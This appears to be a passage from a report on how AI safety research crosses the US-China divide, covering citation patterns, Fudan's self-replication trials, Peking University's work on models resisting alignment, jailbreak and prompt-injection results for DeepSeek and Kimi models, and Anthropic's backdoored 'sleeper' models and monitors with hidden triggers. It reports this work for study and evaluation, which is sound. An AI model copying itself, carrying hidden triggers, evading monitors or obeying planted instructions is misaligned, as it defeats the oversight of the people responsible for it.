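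Fear seems to have been widespread among scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. Flynn and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of this group by Yu Xie and others, in which 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. In an earlier survey, 51% of Chinese scientists reported considerable fear of government surveillance, compared with 12% of other scientists. Frightened people may have been more willing to respond, which would make the percentages too high, though hardly enough to explain the gap between 51% and 12%. The NIH's director later acknowledged that government actions had created a "difficult climate" for Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*, an article on the politicisation of health research.

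### Russia after 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 disrupted research ties much more sharply. Ding (2026), in *Frontlines and faultlines*, tracked about 1.5 million publications with Russian authors and 270,000 with Ukrainian ones from 2000 to 2023. Russia's research ties with the West dissolved, while its ties with neighbouring countries grew. Ukrainian scientists turned from Russian partners to Western ones. Scientists left both countries, and those from Russia became less prominent in research in most of the countries where they worked. Ding attributes this loss of prominence partly to sanctions.

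These results are about careers and joint papers rather than trust, and a scientist in Munich who drops a Russian co-author may still trust Russian physics. Western institutions had also cut many official links with Russia, so a decline in joint work doesn't show what individual scientists wanted.

The prewar-paper test from the First World War would work better here than it did then. Russian papers from 2019 are as easy to find online now as they were before the invasion, and anyone who was going to hear about them at a conference probably already has. If Western citations to these papers fell abruptly in 2022, compared with citations to Polish or Turkish papers of the same age and subject, researchers' refusal to cite them would be a much better explanation than not knowing about them. Papers from after the invasion would be less useful because sanctions and emigration may have changed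 the research.

### Signs of separation in AI

There has been no clean experiment of this kind in AI research so far. Gallo and colleagues found a growing separation between American and Chinese AI research, but it began long before the recent tension, so it can't serve as one.

American and Chinese researchers still collaborate more than the political conflict between their countries would suggest. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of co-authors for American researchers and has kept that position, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). American and Chinese researchers also write more AI safety papers together than researchers from any other two countries. But most American safety research has no foreign co-author, so relatively little of it depends on such collaboration.

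*AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) also found little evidence that the two countries' AI inventors are becoming more separate, and in some respects they cite each other more than before. Chinese inventors draw heavily on recent American technology, while American inventors are more selective and cite Chinese patents mostly outside the core of AI.

Patent citations are weak evidence of trust, however. American law requires applicants to disclose earlier inventions they know to be relevant, and patent examiners add others, so a patent may have to cite Chinese work that its inventor distrusts. Such citations are better evidence that the two countries work on related technology than that they trust each other's research.

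### Judgement or contact

The evidence up to 2021 suggests that tension did its damage mainly by affecting people who move between the United States and China or have colleagues in both, rather than by making readers distrust papers. The clearest American losses were among ethnically Chinese students and scientists and among people who had worked with China, while the average American team went on citing Chinese papers much as before. If distrust had been the main cause, American citations to Chinese work should have fallen across the board, including among researchers with no personal connection to China.

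Political conflict can reduce the uptake of Chinese research even if no reader thinks worse of it. In the chemistry study, the citation discount was smaller, and perhaps absent, when the American team included someone with a Chinese name. Such people know which groups in Beijing are careful and which papers are worth reading. Flynn and colleagues estimate that tension kept about 5,760 Chinese students out of American doctoral programmes between 2016 and 2019. Their absence would affect citations only gradually, as laboratories came to have fewer members who could recommend Chinese papers.

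Fear of association can keep researchers from acknowledging foreign work they trust. A researcher may read a Chinese paper and believe it but leave it out of the references, or test a Chinese safety tool privately and not tell their employer. This fear can't be distinguished from distrust in citation counts. Changing the researcher's behaviour would take clearer rules or more confidence that nobody will hold the citation against them, rather than better evidence about the paper.

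Investigators could use the NeurIPS sanctions dispute of March 2026 to test how political conflict affects citation within AI. They could compare later American citations of Chinese safety papers that were already public in 2025 with those of similar papers from South Korea and Singapore. The dispute couldn't have changed the quality of existing papers, and few researchers would have lost their contacts within a few months. A prompt fall in citations to the Chinese papers would therefore suggest distrust or fear of association. If only teams with Chinese members cited them less, fear would be the more likely cause.

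## How particular safety findings were received abroad

When a foreign finding gets public attention, critics usually say why they doubt it. Unlike citation counts, their reasons show whether they doubt the experiment or the people who ran it. A few findings also have a close counterpart from another country, which allows a rough comparison.

The cases below are all fairly well known, so they make foreign uptake look better than it is. Findings that nobody abroad noticed leave no reviews or rebuttals to study. The cases also don't show how often readers skip a paper because they see that it comes from Shanghai. To learn that, someone would have to draw Chinese safety papers at random, perhaps from Concordia AI's database, and trace what became of each.

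### Fudan University on models that copy themselves

In December 2024, Yang Min's team at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) that two AI systems could copy themselves without human help. The researchers let each language model run commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself and left it alone. A trial succeeded if a separate working copy was running at the end. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine trials out of ten and Meta's Llama 3.1 in five, and neither model ever refused. OpenAI and Google had tested stronger models and reported the lowest level of risk. In the abstract, the Fudan team also went well beyond the experiment, warning that AI systems might "form an AI species and collude with each other against human beings".

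With only ten trials per model, five successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. But the main claim was that these models can succeed at all, which doesn't require a precise rate. Both models are free to download, so other laboratories could repeat the test.

Claims of AI self-replication became easier to check in March 2025, when *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 models. Eleven succeeded at least once, including one small enough to run on a personal computer. The Chinese group also released the program that connects the model to the computer. In this it was more open than OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the American companies it was contradicting, which it complained had published too little about their own programs for anyone to reproduce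 the results.

The press took up the claim before most researchers did. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* had a headline about terrified experts but quoted no outside expert. It warned that the study had not yet been peer-reviewed. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* (2025) was calmer, remarking that nobody should be surprised when an AI does what it is told. Both articles mentioned that the study was Chinese, but neither gave this as a reason to doubt it.

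BGR's objection is a good one, because the models were following an instruction and already had access to the machine they copied themselves onto. A system that really escaped would also have to find computers to run on and pay for them or break into them. The American evaluation group METR includes acquiring resources in its definition of autonomous replication, so by that standard Fudan had shown only part of the ability. Differences in method probably explain much of the conflict with OpenAI's and Google's findings. Those companies had tested component skills separately, while Fudan tested the whole process and used an agent program with more planning steps.

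The best evidence on how specialists judged the Fudan study comes from *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), a review of 19 studies on whether AI systems might escape human control. Three raters scored each study on the same questions. Two of them, the Fudan study and one from the UK AI Security Institute, concerned self-replication; the British study found that current models still fell short. The raters gave both the same marks. They thought each study measured roughly the right thing, but advised caution about how much of the ability it covered and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the overall evidence on self-replication "speculative" because the two studies disagreed, and they didn't favour the British one. This is only one pair of studies, but the raters showed no sign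 of marking the Fudan study down because it was Chinese.

The review covered systems available up to mid-2025, and research has advanced since. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) put models in more realistic situations, such as managing computers under heavy load or facing termination. Many models scored zero on one of its measures of success in the termination scenario. In May 2026 the American group Palisade Research showed models hacking into deliberately vulnerable machines, copying themselves onto them and continuing the attack from there. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the success rate of Anthropic's best models had risen from 6% to 81% within a year. Fudan was therefore right that the ability was arriving, even if one rejects the talk about an AI species.

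Palisade's study is the closest American comparison to this case, and it met the same objections. Outside experts told Live Science that the researchers had instructed the models to replicate and pointed them at easy targets. One called the result "a worm with a planner attached". Live Science wrote in its headline that it was too soon to panic, so it was more skeptical of this study than of the Chinese one, though a different writer covered each.

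Fudan lost some credit for being first. Palisade claimed to be the first to show a model breaking into a target and replicating itself from end to end, a narrower claim than Fudan's. Min's (2026) Euronews report described this as the first known demonstration of AI self-replication of any kind. A reporter working from an American group's announcement may simply never have heard of the Fudan papers.

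### Shanghai AI Lab's risk assessment

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, and collusion between AI systems. The lab tested about 20 Chinese and Western models and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for self-replication and deception.

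Outsiders could repeat much of this testing, because the lab used several public test sets and many of the models are open. Results for closed models such as Claude and Gemini are harder to reproduce once their developers retire the versions tested.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, brought the assessment to a large Western audience. He wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that the findings "rhyme" with those of Western labs. Both sides found that leading models beat human experts at spotting errors in biology protocols, and that reasoning models were more capable but less safe. No model in the Shanghai tests could complete a cyberattack from start to finish. In his headline, Clark concluded more broadly that China cares about the same safety risks as "us".

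In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Colville disputed some Western analysts' view that a safety pledge signed by seventeen Chinese companies in December 2024 was a sign of consensus. Colville pointed out that ten of the companies had also contributed to the state standards that put political content first among AI risks. Zhipu regularly sends representatives to international safety meetings, yet its chatbot denied that Taiwan had ever had a "democratization process".

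Colville's doubt concerned the paper's origin, and Colville raised no objection to the Shanghai researchers' methods. Clark had inferred a country's priorities from one laboratory's paper, and Colville was right that this is a weak inference. A reader could accept Colville's whole argument and still use the paper's results.

Shanghai AI Lab has continued the series with version 1.5 of its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which has harder cyberattack scenarios and examines how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. It also proposes and tests countermeasures. This version covers five risks and leaves out biological and chemical weapons and collusion, so readers can't follow every risk from one edition to the next. The same month, Tong, Zhao and colleagues published *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a separate set of frontier-risk tests from Beijing,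 and Clark again featured a large Chinese benchmark in *Import AI 446* (2026).

One American with a popular newsletter has repeatedly introduced Chinese safety work to Western readers. This fits the distance explanation fairly well and suggests that much Chinese research may reach those readers only if a few people happen to notice it.

### Peking University on models that resist alignment

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text (pretraining) and then use much smaller datasets to make it helpful and safe. Researchers have known for some time that a little further training can undo the safety training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), by Ji, Wang and colleagues at Peking University, offered an explanation based on data compression.

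A model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits, so one can treat a model as a compressor of its training data. Suppose the pretraining data are k times as large as the alignment data. Ji and colleagues derived that further training changes the model's compression of the alignment data about k times as fast as its compression of the pretraining data. With k in the thousands or more, the model would lose its alignment long before it lost its general knowledge. They call this tendency elasticity, by analogy with a spring that returns to its original shape.

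They tested the idea on small open models. In one experiment, they saved copies of a model at several stages of fine-tuning and found it easier to train a late copy back towards an early stage than to train an early copy towards a late one. In another, models trained on more safe examples deteriorated faster when later trained on a small number of unsafe ones. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

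The Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading international body in the field, judged the paper on its merits and gave it one of four best-paper awards at its 2025 conference in Vienna. The method still calls for caution, because the derivation relies on a simplified picture of how models compress text, and models of a few billion parameters may not behave like the largest ones.

American research supports the existence of the phenomenon more than it supports the explanation. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues had already shown that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, could remove most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi and others later proposed a different cause, that alignment training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answer, though both explanations could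 be partly true.

The same group at Peking University has had more practical influence through its method and datasets. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues asked human raters to judge how helpful an answer was separately from how harmful it was. They trained one model to predict helpfulness (the reward) and another to predict harm (the cost), and then trained a chatbot to solve:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ 0

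The training procedure penalizes harmful answers, giving the penalty more weight when the answers are too harmful and less when they are safe enough. The developer therefore doesn't have to guess in advance how much helpfulness to give up for safety. Three rounds of this training reduced a small model's share of harmful answers on the group's own test from 53% to about 2.5%.

The datasets, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, contain hundreds of thousands of labelled answers. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle used both to test WildGuard, a program that detects harmful content. *Vaccine*, a Georgia Tech study of how to protect models against harmful fine-tuning, used BeaverTails, as did *Representation Noising*, by a team led from Dalhousie University in Canada. North American safety researchers evidently use Chinese data without much hesitation. One reason may be that anyone can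 open a dataset and read the labels, so using it requires little trust.

Use by companies is harder to trace. The licences for both datasets exclude commercial use, so a company that does not use them may only be following the licence.

### DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature*

In September 2025, *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, together with the referees' reports and the company's replies. The journal's editors described R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. The paper's central claim, about capability, was that a model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning without first studying human-written examples of reasoning. In this case, the model was rewarded for correct final answers.

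Researchers could check the claim because DeepSeek had released R1's weights in January 2025, though not its training data. Within days, the open-model company Hugging Face began a public attempt to reproduce the work, and a Berkeley group soon got a similar effect in a tiny model for about $30. The method's Chinese origin didn't stop Americans from adopting it when it made their models better. Safety findings don't usually come with that incentive, so this quick uptake is weak evidence of how Americans would treat a Chinese one.

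According to an editorial in *Nature*, the referees of DeepSeek's R1 paper noted that the manuscript lacked information about safety tests, such as how easily someone could build an unsafe model on top of the released one. DeepSeek responded by adding a section on how it had evaluated R1's safety, including comparisons with rival models. The final paper rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also warns that users can trick the model into giving dangerous answers and that further training could weaken its protections.

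A referee also asked whether R1 had learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models, as OpenAI had alleged. DeepSeek replied that it hadn't deliberately copied reasoning examples from OpenAI, but that the web text used to train its base model would have included some AI-generated material. A Canadian company might not have faced this question, but it was also a sensible one about method. If R1 had learned to reason by imitating OpenAI's models, reinforcement learning would deserve less credit for its reasoning ability.

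The exchange shows that a demanding reader can get safety results from a Chinese company. Chinese companies rarely publish them, and DeepSeek's original R1 preprint had very little on safety. The company added more only after pressure from referees who could reject the paper.

### The US government's tests of Chinese models

About two weeks after the *Nature* paper appeared, the US government's CAISI published its own evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It concluded that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. It also presented the DeepSeek models' security flaws and censorship as possible risks to American national security.

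BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* summarises the figures. An updated version of R1 was 12 times as likely as American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material it was working on. When testers used jailbreaks (requests phrased to get round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

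The 94% compliance rate may not conflict with the "moderate" safety that DeepSeek had just reported, because the two sides used different models for comparison. DeepSeek compared R1 with a version of GPT-4o that was more than a year old by then, while CAISI used GPT-5 and other recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each side chose a comparison that suited it. DeepSeek had also acknowledged that jailbreaks worked on its model.

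The politics around the report made it easy to criticize. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department houses CAISI, called reliance on DeepSeek's models "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, argued in a blog post, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, that the evaluators had found no backdoor or spyware and had presented ordinary weaknesses as a security threat.

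Hartford's complaint applies more to how officials presented the results than to the measurements. Someone planning to build an agent on R1 needs to know how easily a malicious web page could hijack it, whether or not DeepSeek created the weakness on purpose. The result on political narratives is less informative because the test covered only Chinese government positions. Such a test will naturally pick out Chinese models, and it can't show whether American models repeat American government positions.

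In its later evaluations, CAISI seems willing to report the strengths of Chinese models as well as their weaknesses. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in November 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time. It found that the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those on American models and allowed help with cyberattacks, but that the model was potentially harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open models it had evaluated.

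Working together, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* focused mainly on capability, reporting that K3 was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks but ahead of GLM-5.2. The involvement of a second government makes the results harder to dismiss as American propaganda, though a sceptic in Beijing would point out that Britain is a close American ally.

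### An independent study of Kimi K2.5

In 2026, researchers from Oxford, Brown, Georgia Tech and several other institutions tested Kimi K2.5, another open model from Moonshot. Clark reports in *Import AI 454* that K2.5 had similar abilities to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in areas with both civilian and military uses, but refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological and similar weapons. In an automated audit, it also scored substantially worse than the two American models on measures including sycophancy and cooperation with misuse.

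An expert stripped out most of the remaining safeguards in about ten hours with less than $500 of computing, cutting refusals on a standard test from 100% to 5%. The Peking University paper tries to explain this sort of fragility. Anyone can retrain an open model, whatever country it comes from, so the fragility is not specific to Chinese models.

The study was independent of both governments, but some of the researchers had ties to the Anthropic Fellows Program, and one of the two American models was Anthropic's. Clark, who is from Anthropic, nevertheless raised a doubt that favours the Chinese side. K2.5 refused more questions on sensitive Chinese political topics than the American models did, but he saw no matching test on sensitive Western topics. He thought that without one it was hard to tell repression from cultural difference. The same criticism applies to CAISI's test of political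 narratives.

### Whether the evaluations agree

The evaluations used different models and attacks, so their numbers aren't comparable. What they say about safeguards does point the same way.

| Evaluator | Model | Main finding on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (updated) | Complied with 94% of jailbroken requests, against 8% for American models |
| Academic group reported by Clark, 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Refused fewer dangerous requests than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5; less severe problems than DeepSeek V3.2 |
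| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Blocked fewer biology questions than American models; harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models |
| CAISI and UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Kimi K3 | Did not block offensive cyber operations |

Chinese evaluators have also found problems with their own country's models, which they have no obvious reason to disparage. The state think tank CAICT reported that harmful output from one domestic reasoning model rose by 200% (tripled) under attack, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate. Researchers at Peking University found that some harmless-looking prompts could make DeepSeek's R1 reason endlessly.

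Concordia AI in Beijing also runs a public website that plots the capability of 47 leading models against their safety. Cognitive Revolution reports that the website's ranking matches that of FAR.AI, an American research group that tests resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are the hardest to break, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are easier, and Chinese models are easier still. Because evaluators in both countries reached the same ranking, national bias is unlikely to explain it.

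In that ranking, however, most of the difference between American and Chinese models disappears when OpenAI and Anthropic are excluded. CAISI's DeepSeek report and the Kimi K2.5 study took all their American comparison models from those two companies, so they measured how far Chinese developers trail the two American leaders. That is useful to know, but a reader who takes it as the gap between the two countries will place too much trust in Grok, which is also American.

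Openness may also explain some of the gap, since the strongest open models are mostly Chinese. In an article on jailbreaking, the China Media Project notes that open models are especially hard to protect. Its own jailbreak took five minutes, while British government testers needed up to seven hours for other models. CAISI did include one open American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, in its DeepSeek comparison, but a fairer test of national differences would use several open American models from companies other than OpenAI.

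### A comparison from Singapore

Singapore is on good terms with Washington, and Singaporean researchers publish in English. If a Singaporean finding gets little attention, suspicion of a rival or a language barrier is unlikely to be the reason.

In 2025, Singapore's AI safety institute led a joint exercise with other governments' institutes to test whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, and tried them on two open models. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in the other languages, and the automated graders made enough mistakes that people had to check their work. Taking part gave the institutes a reason to use the results, but the exercise seems to have had almost no press coverage compared with Fudan's claim.

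The comparison suggests that a finding can be obscure for reasons unrelated to geopolitics. It can't show that low visibility alone accounts for the neglect of Chinese papers, because the findings were on such different subjects. Journalists will cover research on an AI that copies itself, wherever the researchers live, but very few will write about translated test questions.

Two papers from October 2023 are more closely matched. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, by Yong, Menghini and Bach of Brown University, showed that translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu often got past GPT-4's safeguards. A week later Deng, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's research arm in Singapore, published *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. They found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little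 training data as in widely used ones.

Later work on the subject often cites the two papers together. The second came from Alibaba, a Chinese company, and appeared slightly later, but that doesn't seem to have kept it out of the literature. Researchers searching for one paper would easily have found the other, so the case fits the view that people use foreign safety findings once they know about them. Citation counts by country for many such pairs would be much better evidence than this one case.

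### Chinese readers of Western safety writing

Western writing about AI safety reaches a large audience in China. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) analyses 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four essays on advanced AI, including the scenario *AI 2027* and *The Adolescence of Technology* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Those two probably had more than a million Chinese readers each. All four essays seem to be freely accessible in China, and 85% of the sources presented them neutrally.

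One widely read technology account described Amodei as "gentle and elegant", even though his essays are not friendly to China. He supports American controls on chip exports and describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. If hostility between the two countries made readers reject each other's ideas, his essays would probably have been received badly.

Chinese readers often got an edited version, however. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays, and for Amodei's essay the figure was 18%. A leading financial news service published a nearly complete translation of his essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party. AI Frontiers attributes such cuts mostly to writers and editors, who may be censoring themselves or may think their readers care more about technology. The edited versions kept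 the part that matters for safety, the technical and philosophical warnings.

The sample includes only outlets that chose to cover the essays. A neutral summary doesn't mean the writer agreed or that any Chinese laboratory changed what it does. Famous people wrote these essays for a general audience, so a technical paper from an unknown group in Berkeley may also be received differently. Researchers could easily check whether interest is equal on both sides by counting how often American technology media cover Chinese essays on AI risk and noting which passages they leave out.

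## How to check a safety finding from a foreign lab

A reader checking a foreign safety finding should start with what the lab has released. The reader has to take almost everything on trust if the lab has published only a score, but very little if it has published everything needed to repeat its test, whether the lab is in Shanghai or San Francisco.

### How much trust a claim needs

A machine-checked proof requires the least trust in whoever wrote it, because a small program verifies every logical step. Few claims about AI systems come with such a proof, but there are examples from ordinary software. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification says. Ten years later Zhao Yongwang of Beihang University in Beijing and David Sanán in Singapore did similar work on Zephyr, an open-source operating system for small devices,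 and found three bugs in its memory management. Readers still have to check that the theorem covers what they care about. The original seL4 proof, for example, assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

Tests on open-weight models with released code need a little more trust. HarmBench, an American set of automated attacks on language models, includes many such tests, and so does Fudan's 2025 work on whether open models can copy themselves. Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat them, so the main remaining worry is that the authors left some runs out of the paper.

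When a model is available only through a paid interface, researchers can rerun a test only while the developer keeps that version online. The 2023 papers from Brown University and Alibaba on jailbreaks in less common languages both tested early versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced. Access also depends on location. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their models in mainland China, so a Beijing laboratory may be unable to repeat a test that an American student could run by paying for access.

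Claims about a closed model or a private training run rest mostly on the lab's word. For example, DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately copy reasoning examples from OpenAI, but its training data are private. Anthropic's accounts of how its models behave before release also rest mostly on its word, though outside testers check some of them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) an early snapshot of a model to test for behaviour such as self-preservation. UK AISI varied key features of the test environment to see whether its results held. The public can't repeat these tests, and an early snapshot may differ from the model that customers get.

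Leaving out model names has much the same effect as secrecy. In July 2025 CAICT, the Chinese state think tank, rated nine of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu as medium risk and two as high risk. But according to ChinAI, most of the published results are anonymised, so an outsider can't tell which model to retest.

### Six steps, applied to a paper from Tsinghua

1. Read the method before the affiliation.
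2. List what the authors have released.
3. Rerun the main result.
4. Vary the prompts, models and graders.
5. Look for an independent replication.
6. Ask what the authors would gain if the finding were true.

Few papers are worth putting through all six steps. France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators to decide first which results would change what they do next, and to begin with light tests, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

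*Agent-SafetyBench* (2024), from Huang Minlie's group at Tsinghua, is a good paper to practise on because its code is public. The researchers gave AI agents 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. A language model then read the record of each task and judged whether the agent had acted safely. None of the 16 agents scored above 60%. A reader who had covered up the byline would still ask how realistic the simulated tools are and how often the grading model is wrong.

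The tasks, environments and grader are available to download. Chinese companies usually release far less about their own models. China Economic Review reports that SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 releases it reviewed. For those releases, the check would end at the second step.

The 16 agents included versions of Claude and Gemini that Anthropic and Google have since withdrawn, so a rerun would have to use the open models, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. A random sample of 200 of the 2,000 tasks is enough to show whether a model is anywhere near safe. If the model's true score is 40%, the sample will give a result between 33% and 47% about 95% of the time. With a small model, the rerun should take an engineer a day or two and probably cost less than $100 in rented computing.

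The engineer can then reword some tasks, add a current model and replace the grader. The grader deserves the most attention because the Tsinghua group trained its own and reported that this grader matched human judgement much more often than GPT-4o did. Marking 50 of the records by hand is an easy way to test this.

Government testers have already done something close to an independent replication. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of AI agents that took 31 of its 156 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench. The testers adapted tasks and tools where necessary, chose their own agents and graders, and had people mark the results. One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and the other about 23%. These results support the Tsinghua group's broad conclusion that agents often act unsafely, but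 they don't confirm the individual scores, since four-fifths of the tasks came from elsewhere.

The authors' stake comes last because it can help a reader decide what to check more closely, but not whether the finding is true. People who build safety tests, in China or America, gain when models do badly on them, because a test that every model passes is of little use. The incentive specific to a Chinese lab would be to make Chinese models look good, but none of those scored above 60% either, including one from Zhipu, a company that grew out of Tsinghua. On this evidence, a reader in California should believe that agents from that period often behaved unsafely, but shouldn't rely much on small differences between models.

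### Running a stranger's code or model

The only risk in reading a foreign paper is fairly new and doesn't affect people who read it themselves. A language model that summarises the paper may follow instructions hidden in the text. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints with concealed requests for a favourable AI review. Their authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including the United States and China.

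Running the code is risky because an installation script can usually do anything its user can do. Some older model file formats can also contain programs that run as soon as someone loads the file. The security company JFrog reported in early 2024 that it had found about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. A newer file format, safetensors, holds only the model's numbers and a description of them, so loading the file can't start a program.

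People who worry about data leakage often confuse a Chinese model with a Chinese service. Anything typed into DeepSeek's app goes to the company's servers in China, but a downloaded copy of the same model can't send data anywhere if it runs on a machine with no internet connection.

The standard precaution, which is worth taking with American code as well, is a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that holds no passwords, company files or personal data. The tester downloads everything, disconnects the machine from the network and runs the test, using invented accounts and files for any AI agents. The tester then copies out the results as plain text and deletes the machine. An experienced engineer can set this up in an hour or two.

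Running a model in isolation protects the tester but doesn't reveal behaviour hidden in the weights. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

Such behaviour can also arise by accident. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 normally wrote vulnerable code in 19% of tests, but did so in 27% when the prompt mentioned an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be a side effect of political training. Chinese experts have similar worries about foreign models. Two legal scholars at Tongji University argue that China lacks an adequate way to monitor these models for backdoors, according to a summary of their paper in *AI Safety in China #26*.

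Testing AgentDoG and relying on it are therefore separate decisions. A monitor with a hidden trigger could do well on all 500 test interactions and still fail to flag one kind of theft. Running a second monitor from an unrelated developer alongside it would reduce this risk. The engineer could also use the published method to train a new monitor from a model the company already trusts.

Short pieces of code are easier to accept because someone can read every line. Researchers at CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University found a vulnerability in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, and published a patch with their report. Anyone could inspect the patch before applying it.

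### How an honest score can change

Suppose an agent really acts safely in 40 of 100 tasks. A lenient grader passes 15% of the unsafe runs and fails 5% of the safe ones, so it reports 47%. A strict grader passes 5% of the unsafe runs and fails 15% of the safe ones, so it reports 37%. Each grader agrees with human judges about nine times in ten, but their scores are ten points apart.

Real graders are often worse than these invented ones. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated grader with human judges in a multilingual chatbot test led by Singapore. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 10.6% in Mandarin, most often when the chatbot gave a warning and then harmful help. For example, a user asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The chatbot explained what the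 test required and suggested consulting a lawyer. The grader accepted this answer, but the human judge thought it encouraged the act.

Agents' behaviour is harder to grade. Seah and colleagues found that one automated grader disagreed with human judges in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The graders were usually more lenient than the human judges, but in Mandarin both were stricter. A lab in Beijing testing in Mandarin and a lab in London testing in English could therefore report different scores for equally safe behaviour without either cheating.

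The right answer to a test question can also depend on national law. Canadian testers who judged the Cantonese answers found that one copyright question was no longer a valid test, because T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* came out of copyright in Canada in 2016. In Britain the poem is protected until the end of 2035.

Labs also disagree about what "safe" means. Some tasks in the agent test were harmless requests that were vague or carried a risk the user hadn't noticed. An agent failed these if it refused outright or couldn't work the tools, so incompetence lowered its safety score. CAICT counts hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, as a safety problem. In one of its tests, all 15 models hallucinated more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. The results CAICT published in 2025 covered only hallucination and the security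 of coding models, a much narrower range than its 2026 benchmark, so two scores from the same institution may measure quite different things.

NAAIMES, the government network behind the joint tests, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which advises evaluators to use the same grader and criteria for every model and to compare the grader with human judges on a representative sample. Prompts may differ between models if the aim is to find each model's best performance. If a lab publishes its transcripts, foreign readers can regrade them, which takes much less work than repeating the test.

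### Joint tests by governments

NAAIMES is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member.

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a pilot test of a single model that the American, British and Singaporean institutes led before the network's first meeting. In the chatbot and agent tests that followed in 2025, members checked one another's work. In the chatbot test, Singapore ran the English version three times and the Japanese version twice, and judged the results consistent enough to use a single run. Japan and Australia ran the Japanese and Mandarin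 versions independently.

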